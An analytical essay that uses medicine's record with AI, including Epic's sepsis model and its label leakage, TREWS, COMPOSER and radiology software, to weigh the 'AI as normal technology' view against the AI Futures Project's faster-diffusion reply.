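# Medicine's slow uptake of AI as evidence about how fast AI spreads

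## The medical gap and the two opposed readings of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that takes over part of the work of doctors and nurses. Different systems read scans, predict which patients are about to get worse, write up consultations, and suggest diagnoses. Until about 2022, nearly all of them did one narrow job, and a hospital had to buy and install them. By contrast, large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and a doctor or patient can ask one a medical question on a phone.

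AI systems have matched or beaten doctors on tests for years, but proof that patients do better as a result has come much more slowly. This lag matters outside medicine because forecasters disagree about how long capable AI will take to change the rest of society, and medicine has been trying to use AI for longer than most fields. Some forecasters take medicine's record as a sign that change will be slow everywhere. Others point to the doctors who already consult chatbots and conclude that AI will spread quickly.

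### High scores, few trials

The medicine chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's institute HAI, documents both sides of the contrast. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which sets several AI agents to work on a single case, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one practising physicians with five to twenty years of experience correctly diagnosed about 20%. The physicians had to work without their usual tools, so the comparison overstates the software's advantage.

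Other results are harder to explain away. Researchers gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, 76 real cases from an emergency department. Experts who did not know whose answers they were grading rated the model's diagnosis exact or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the stage of the visit. Two attending physicians scored lower at every stage.

The evidence from live care is thinner. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI. Most manufacturers took the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to run a new trial. Singh and colleagues, whose analysis Stanford HAI cites, reviewed the 1,016 authorisations up to the end of 2024 and found that only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from a randomised trial.

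The high scores belong to language models that reason about cases, while most of the authorised devices read images, so the two halves of the gap do not quite match. The shortage of trials also leaves the benefits unproven, but a device that nobody has tested properly may still be helping people. Researchers are running more of the right studies, and papers on prospective trials of imaging AI rose from 417 in 2024 to 536 in 2025. But on diagnosis, where the scores are most impressive, Stanford HAI still calls it an open question whether better reasoning by AI leads to better outcomes for patients.

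*Test performance* is how well an AI system does on exams, stored images or written cases, outside live care. *Patient benefit* is a measured improvement in health, safety or access when people use the system in live care. The *translation gap* is the delay or shortfall between the two.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to change society about as deeply as those did, and about as slowly, over decades, because institutions set the pace. This is the *normal technology view*.

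Their argument depends on dividing "progress in AI" into four parts that move at different speeds. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as LLMs. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require firms to reorganise and norms and laws to change. A model that passes a medical exam is an invention, and much more has to happen before a hospital has rebuilt its admissions process around it.

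Narayanan and Kapoor begin with safety. In earlier work they helped list about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit another crime, which child is at risk of maltreatment, or what an insurer can expect to pay out, and then make decisions about them. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of neural network underneath today's LLMs. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to caution, which they consider reasonable because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing how it will behave in use. Their medical example is the sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. They note that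 regulators such as the FDA often enforce this caution, and predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

Outside such areas, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people and organisations still take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think that headlines about record-breaking adoption leave out *intensity of use*, meaning how often, for how long and for which tasks adopters use a system. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try.

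Electrification is their main precedent, as the economic historian Paul David analysed it. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners held back partly because adding electricity to their existing factories saved them little. Large gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around the production line, which required new buildings and new methods of controlling the process. The redesign also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to change how they hired and trained. Nobody could have planned all this in advance, and firms in one industry after another had to work it out by experiment.

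AI developers also have to experiment slowly when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars were developed through a similar loop of trying, collecting data and improving, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how many cars developers could put on the road in each round.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this says very little about its ability to practise law. The exam relies heavily on memorised knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and hardly tests the skills a lawyer uses with a client. They argue that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They propose building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. The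 *validity gap* is the part of the translation gap that exists because a test did not measure what the real task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite medicine at several points, though their argument does not depend on it. Besides the sepsis alert and the FDA, they mention healthcare privacy rules, which limit the data AI companies can learn from, and drug testing, where society will not allow more experiments on people just because an AI system could use the results. But their count of old-fashioned models comes from predictions about individuals in several fields, their history from factories, and their best example of a misleading test from law.

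The sepsis alert is also an awkward example of slow diffusion, because hospitals had already adopted it and doctors were receiving its false alarms. It illustrates a misleading test, and perhaps too little caution. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call for more empirical work on how long the lag lasts in different applications, and why.

### The reply: doctors did not wait

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years. Its answer to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, appeared in the summer of 2025. The group disagrees most deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor about a *takeoff*, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI has automated AI research. But it also disputes their account of diffusion on its own terms, with medicine as its leading example.

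The AI Futures Project replies that hospital prediction tools belong to the 2010s. A company would spend heavily on one proprietary model. The hospital's medical director would then meet with everyone concerned, pay the company millions, hire specialists to connect the model to the hospital's systems, and send the doctors on training courses. Every step needed the institution's consent, and even the boldest hospital is fairly cautious. The AI Futures Project accepts that such tools spread poorly, but thinks the technology has since bypassed them.

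Doctors can use a chatbot without any of those meetings. Scott Alexander, a member of the group who is also a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues ask a model to check their treatment plans for red flags. The group regards this as a deeper use of AI than reading a probability of sepsis off a screen, and it happened mostly without hospitals deciding to adopt it. Some patients also consult chatbots directly instead of seeing a doctor. The group attributes the difference to the generality of LLMs. A professional can consult one much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, whereas hardly anyone could have set up a 2010s prediction model for private use, or would have wanted to.

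The group concludes from this that, in general, the most aggressive adopters set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have been watching the most conservative ones. This rule is plausible where adopters compete. For example, a politician who is better at using a new medium can win an election even if some government archive still avoids computers. The rule fits medicine less well, because a patient in a slow hospital gains nothing from a fast hospital in another city. The average adopter therefore matters more to a population's health than the most aggressive one. Even a decade of slow adoption by hospitals would have little effect on the AI Futures Project's forecast, since the adopters it cares most about are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

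### Where the 76% comes from

According to the reply, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. That would be remarkably high less than two years after ChatGPT came out, so the figure is worth checking.

It comes from Gliadkovskaya's *Some doctors are using public genAI chatbots in clinical decisions* (2024), published that October in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, which had polled doctors together with Sermo, a social network for physicians. The sample was 107 physicians, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). More importantly, only physicians who already reported using general-purpose LLMs could take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024).

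The 76% is a share of doctors who already used LLMs for something. About 81 of those 107 doctors also used them in clinical decisions. The survey can't show how many doctors use LLMs at all, and its question was not limited to ChatGPT. Coverage of the figure soon left out that it applied only to LLM users. Outsource Accelerator's headline was *76% of physicians rely on ChatGPT for clinical decisions*, and the article quotes a surgeon on Sermo's advisory board who was "not shocked" that every physician in the survey used the models, although the survey included only physicians who did.

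The answers still give some idea of what such users do. More than 60% used the models to check drug interactions, more than half for help with a diagnosis, and 70% for patient education. 97% said they did some vetting of the output.

A survey without the filter found much lower use. In July and August 2025, around the time of the AI Futures Project's reply, the polling company Verasight questioned 839 physicians for its *Physicians Survey*. It found that 54% used no AI in their practice and 21% used it for clinical decision support. Leaving out the non-users and the 2% who were unsure raises the 21% to just under half, so a filter of this kind can more than double the result. Verasight may have missed some use, since a doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot a question at home might not count that as AI "in my practice", but it would have to have missed a great deal for the true figure to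 be 76%.

Verasight also asked the non-users why they did not use AI. A third saw no need for it in their practice, and nearly as many did not know the available tools. About a quarter (24%) said their organisation did not support or permit it, so institutions were still limiting use in some places. This share was 34% among doctors in hospital-based practice and 14% among those in private practice.

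The number doesn't hold up, but the AI Futures Project's point about mechanism doesn't depend on it. Doctors did start using LLMs without any procurement process, and use has kept growing. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports the result of a 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 doctors. It is still unclear how much of this use involves decisions about patients, and whether the patients are better off.

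### Deployment, use and depth of use

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They declined to answer each of Alexander's objections because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but they did address the speed of diffusion, arguing that deployment is not the same as diffusion. *Deployment* means making a system available to users, whether or not they use it. A company can now make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't determine how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

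Their most striking figure is for "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added these models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They also point out that the majority of doctors who "use AI" includes those whose software transcribes dictated notes, and that only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They don't object to asking for second opinions, because even an unreliable model can be good at catching errors, and malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over the decision itself.

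*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also has a good explanation for why adoption feels faster than it is. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections got better, so they had time to learn how to use it. AI tools reach everyone at once, so everyone has to keep deciding whether to use them, and people mostly decide not to, at least for the task at hand.

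More recent figures support each side on a different point. Use of generative AI among individuals in the United States had risen to 62% by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, and Stanford HAI reports that it has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor's early doubt that AI was spreading faster than older technologies looks weaker now, at least for adoption by individuals. Adoption inside organisations is closer to what they expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses US Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26 and reports that 18% of firms used AI, and that 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions.

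The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor guide to importance. People spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retailing. The objection has some force in medicine, where a doctor who asks one question about two drugs may prevent a serious injury in under a minute. Intensity of use is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure what happened to the patients.

### What the two camps now dispute

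By November 2025 the two camps' views of the near future had moved closer. Members of both signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build new ways of working around them. They also agree that AI will soon reach expert level on most existing tests and that test scores overstate practical usefulness, but they disagree about how much.

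If both sides expect today's AI to spread gradually, slow uptake in hospitals does not count against either view. Medicine's record can still help with narrower disputes about how far test scores mislead and whether the obstacles lie in the software or outside it. *Friction* is anything outside an AI system that slows its use, including payment rules, licensing, liability, procurement and habit. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is fundamentally a claim about friction. Restating it in 2025, they argued that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so better technical design will not remove them, and that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising quickly. In a keynote lecture the following summer, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

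*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the latest statement of the position, uses medicine as its worked example. It announced a new research organisation in November 2026 and placed it between two kinds of opponent. One expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. The other replies that clinical trials take years whatever AI does for drug discovery, and considers the matter settled. Kapoor and colleagues think the second reply identifies the right bottleneck but stops too early. They want to know whether drug testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation or changes at the regulators.

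They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's spread more than capability does. But they now put much more weight on removing the limits, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A barrier that people can lower is weak support for a forecast that AI will take decades to spread, unless there is reason to think people won't lower it.

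### Four places where the delay can arise

Medicine's many AI systems were not all delayed at the same stage, though both camps tend to speak of a single medical lag. Sepsis alerts, software that reads X-rays, AI aids for mammography and colonoscopy, chatbots, and *ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have had quite different histories. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the route from laboratory to society into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. He pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence, from benchmarks for the first to economic indicators for the last. We can use these stages to ask where the delay arose for each medical system.

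1. **The test misled.** The system scored well on something other than the job, and its weakness came out in live care or when outsiders checked it. Hospitals that hesitated were right to. A delay of this sort is evidence about AI and the way developers test it, and a more capable system might end it.
2. **No usable product existed.** The method worked, but nobody had turned it into something that a clinic could connect to its records and fit into a working day. More general AI may shorten this stage, as chatbots did for doctors who wanted a second opinion.
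3. **People did not adopt it.** A sound product was on sale and doctors or hospitals left it alone, because no insurer paid for it, say, or because they feared being liable for its mistakes. This is friction in the plainest sense, and the most direct support that medicine could give to the normal technology view.
4. **Adoption brought no benefit.** Hospitals used the system and patients did no better. The hospital may not have reorganised around it, as with the early electric factories, or the software may have speeded up a step that was never holding anything up. One has to make sure that somebody looked, since a benefit that nobody measured is easy to mistake for one that never came.

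## Sepsis alerts: installed widely before they were shown to work

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better the earlier they start, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

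Hospitals had automatic sepsis alerts before they had AI. The community hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* used a fixed rule that triggered a warning whenever a patient showed at least two signs of inflammation and one of failing organs. An early-warning model replaces the rule with a statistical estimate of each patient's risk, which it recalculates from the electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes. It sends an alert when the estimate passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert is useful only if it arrives before the staff have spotted the problem.

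### Hundreds of hospitals, then an independent test

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already kept their records in Epic's software, which made the model easy to add. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the FDA did not have to review the model first. Nobody had yet published an independent check of its accuracy.

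Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of the Epic sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. They attributed its wide use to "ease of integration" and "loose federal regulations", in a passage that the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* quotes. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's medical centre, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

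Researchers usually rate such a model by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

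Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model for its own users. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That could be a real benefit, but the model flagged roughly 38 hospitalisations for each such patient.

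### How the doctors' own orders leaked into the score

One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Since antibiotics are the treatment for sepsis, the model was partly predicting sepsis from a doctor's existing suspicion of it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure on this input, which they describe as a feature from the future, present in the test data but unavailable in real use.

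On the wards, a patient's live record included antibiotic orders from the moment a doctor placed them, and the sepsis model could use them. But by then the doctor had already acted, so a score that rose because of the order gave staff no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this kind of *label leakage* in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They tested the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, leaving out more of the later scores each time. The signs of treatment they counted were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

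| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the one that matters to a patient whose doctor hasn't noticed anything yet, and there the model did no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the model as possibly "cribbing doctors' suspicions". In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of the orders came before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the middle row counts many late alerts as successes.

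Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Any model has less data early in a stay, and the score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's score fell further, to slightly below 0.51.

Epic's internal testing was unlikely to catch the problem. According to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model that detected the intervention would therefore appear to have detected the disease. Testing it on more records with the same labels would have repeated the mistake. To find it, someone had to compare the time of each alert with what the doctors already knew at that point.

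The error in Epic's first model came from the timing of the data, and it can arise just as easily in a simple model as in a complex one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained inputs, but Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, a version of the old statistical technique that they contrast with complex machine learning.

### Why one hospital got better results

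The first model had at least one success, in a randomised quality-improvement study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. When staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Differences between hospitals may explain some of the disagreement. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses at once. Michigan's medical centre takes many such patients. In later data, about 6% of its patients had sepsis, compared with about 2% at MetroHealth. A single national accuracy figure would have been misleading even without the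 leak.

### Epic's second attempt

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, changed the statistical method to gradient-boosted decision trees, and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients.

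*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The old model ran silently for comparison. The new model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. When it correctly flagged sepsis, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the leak of doctors' own suspicions into the score.

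False alarms are still a problem. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The best AUROC figures also somewhat overstate performance, because they are calculated over each patient's whole stay, while a nurse has to decide about one alert at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate models by whole stays. When Wong and colleagues evaluated individual predictions over the next four hours, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. They did not study whether the new model reduced deaths.

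### Two rivals with mortality figures

The largest study is of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes it as a prospective study at several sites, with more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed.

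That is a large difference, but it is between fast and slow responses, not between having TREWS and not having it. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis is more obvious, and those patients might have done better even without the software.

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model at the University of California San Diego, marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate to reduce false alarms. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER's launch in two emergency departments with 1,152 from the five months after. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model of earlier trends predicted without COMPOSER. The paper therefore estimates that COMPOSER cut mortality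 by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%.

More than half of this estimated benefit depends on the prediction, because actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%. The confidence interval was also wide, from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. Still, the alerts could plausibly have reduced deaths by speeding up treatment. Nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Boussina and colleagues did not check whether the alerts also led to unnecessary antibiotics for patients without sepsis.

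The San Diego group has since added a language model for cases where COMPOSER's score is uncertain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* explains that the model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure and other conditions that can be mistaken for sepsis.

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have been small or have measured outcomes other than survival. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of 142 patients that found lower mortality. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under standard care. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured outcomes in real care.

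### The deployments of 2025

Stanford HAI presents TREWS and COMPOSER as two systems with reported reductions in mortality in large deployments in 2025. It describes a rollout of TREWS at 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, with an 18.7% relative fall in sepsis deaths and antibiotic orders 1.85 hours sooner. But the paper it links to for these results dates from 2022, and *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* also traces the 1.85 hours to a 2022 study, so the results can't be from Cleveland in 2025.

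The COMPOSER figures are also older than they look. They come from the San Diego study, whose data end in April 2023, and four fifths of its 6,217 patients arrived before the launch. Boussina and colleagues estimated that COMPOSER saved 22 lives in five months, which scales up to about the 50 lives a year that Stanford HAI estimates. The Cleveland rollout is good evidence that a large hospital group has adopted TREWS, but it is not yet good evidence of how patients fared.

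Some good AI sepsis tools do exist. Epic's second model can pick out many patients before their doctors do, and there is some evidence that TREWS and COMPOSER save lives. None of this evidence comes from a large randomised trial, so the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

### Fast adoption, weak evidence

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first model within about three years, so it is a poor example of AI spreading slowly. The delay came from a misleading test, so the case is much better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about test scores.

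Hospitals were slower to give the model up. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Many of their staff may have been ignoring it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a tool and using it applies here, although a doctor who ignores a bad alert isn't resisting progress.

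The failure doesn't seem to have deterred hospitals from using Epic's next model. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but Wong and colleagues didn't publish their independent test at several centres until February 2026. TREWS's mortality results came out in 2022, and the rollout Stanford HAI describes covers 13 hospitals. If friction slowed any sepsis tools, it was probably those that didn't come with the hospital's record software.

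## Radiology: accurate image readers and a growing number of radiologists

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and CT and MRI scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

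The economist Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew the subject of the prediction well, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and who would do that work instead, which he was in no special position to judge.

Hinton has since given up part of the claim. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But he now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, which would still require training radiologists.

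### A shortage of radiologists

The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. It also found that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Some employers have expanded much more, including the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

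Radiologists' workload has grown faster than their number. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 active job postings for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose from $526,000 in 2024 to $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty* explains that the survey's publisher had to correct the 2024 figure.

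Hospitals offered 1,478 radiology training positions in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), but fewer people applied. Figures from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, show 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023. One Texas radiologist worries that talk of replacement by AI is putting medical students off. The application figures don't record students' reasons, but if some are staying away because of such talk, the prediction that AI will replace radiologists is making the shortage worse.

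### Authorised, bought and used

*Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025, somewhat more than the earlier count that Stanford HAI used. The FDA's radiology panel handled 1,094 of them, and 96.2% of all the authorisations took the 510(k) route. Because about three quarters of the devices are for radiology, the scarcity of randomised trials is largely a problem of imaging software. Singh and colleagues' 2.4% figure excludes devices without any clinical study, so the share of all devices with randomised data is even lower.

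An authorisation allows a company to sell a product but does not show that anyone bought it. The count also includes new versions of devices already on the list.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million American adults from 2018 to 2023 for AI services with their own billing codes. Doctors used such a service for 8,272 of these patients, or about one in 1,900. Use grew about twentyfold, from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three quarters of the total came from one type of product, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

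Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists billed Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, for 83,392 AI services over the same years. Medicare paid for 47.4% of them. In 2023 it paid for 17,014 of 53,586, less than a third. The heart scan again made up most of the paid services, at 90.7%.

These counts are a minimum, because a hospital that subscribes to software that flags possible strokes, or buys a scanner with AI built in, may not bill separately for the AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their figures are better evidence of which AI services insurers pay for than of how many scans involve AI.

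The main reason for the low rate of payment, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, is that most vendors have only a temporary billing code, meant for tracking a new technology, and haven't run the studies of patient benefit they would need to be paid. Insurers that decline to pay on those grounds are responding to a lack of evidence, not obstructing proven software. Some of the low rate is probably still due to friction, because Medicare's coverage rules vary from place to place.

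Surveys give much higher figures because they count any use of AI by a radiologist. One 2024 estimate was 48%. Issue Number One, a student publication at the City University of New York, puts routine use by American radiologists at around 30% in 2025, without naming a source. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* reports that 90% of hospitals have deployed AI, but a hospital counts even if it has a single tool that most of its radiologists never open. Carey also reports that 82.4% of radiology job listings in early 2026 did not mention AI. This is weak evidence of low use, since employers don't usually mention ordinary software in job listings, but it suggests that few of them were considering AI when they recruited.

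### Accurate at one hospital, less accurate at the next

In the Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa tries to explain why demand for radiologists kept rising. Mousa starts with CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and argues that such results rarely carry over to ordinary hospital work.

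A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, which may use different scanners or record their data differently. Developers also tend to leave out of the training data blurred or badly angled images and cases where experts disagree about the diagnosis, so the models do best on cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Yet of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

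A drop of twenty points is the worst case, and Mousa gives no typical figure. But a hospital can't know how large its own drop will be, so it has to check each tool on its own patients, even the tools that turn out to work. Weak testing therefore adds work to adopting any tool. In a 2024 survey by radiologists' professional college, 70% viewed AI tools positively but only 46% said that accuracy met their expectations, which is consistent with this account.

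### One finding at a time

Most models detect a single finding in a single type of image, such as rib fractures on a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the scan. Mousa estimates that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of the scans Americans get.

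This explanation fits the past decade but is getting weaker. Stanford HAI lists newly authorised products that check a CT scan for several urgent conditions at once, including a2z-Unified-Triage from 2025 and a BriefCase system for body CT from 2026. These are still triage tools, which move urgent scans up the queue for a radiologist to read.

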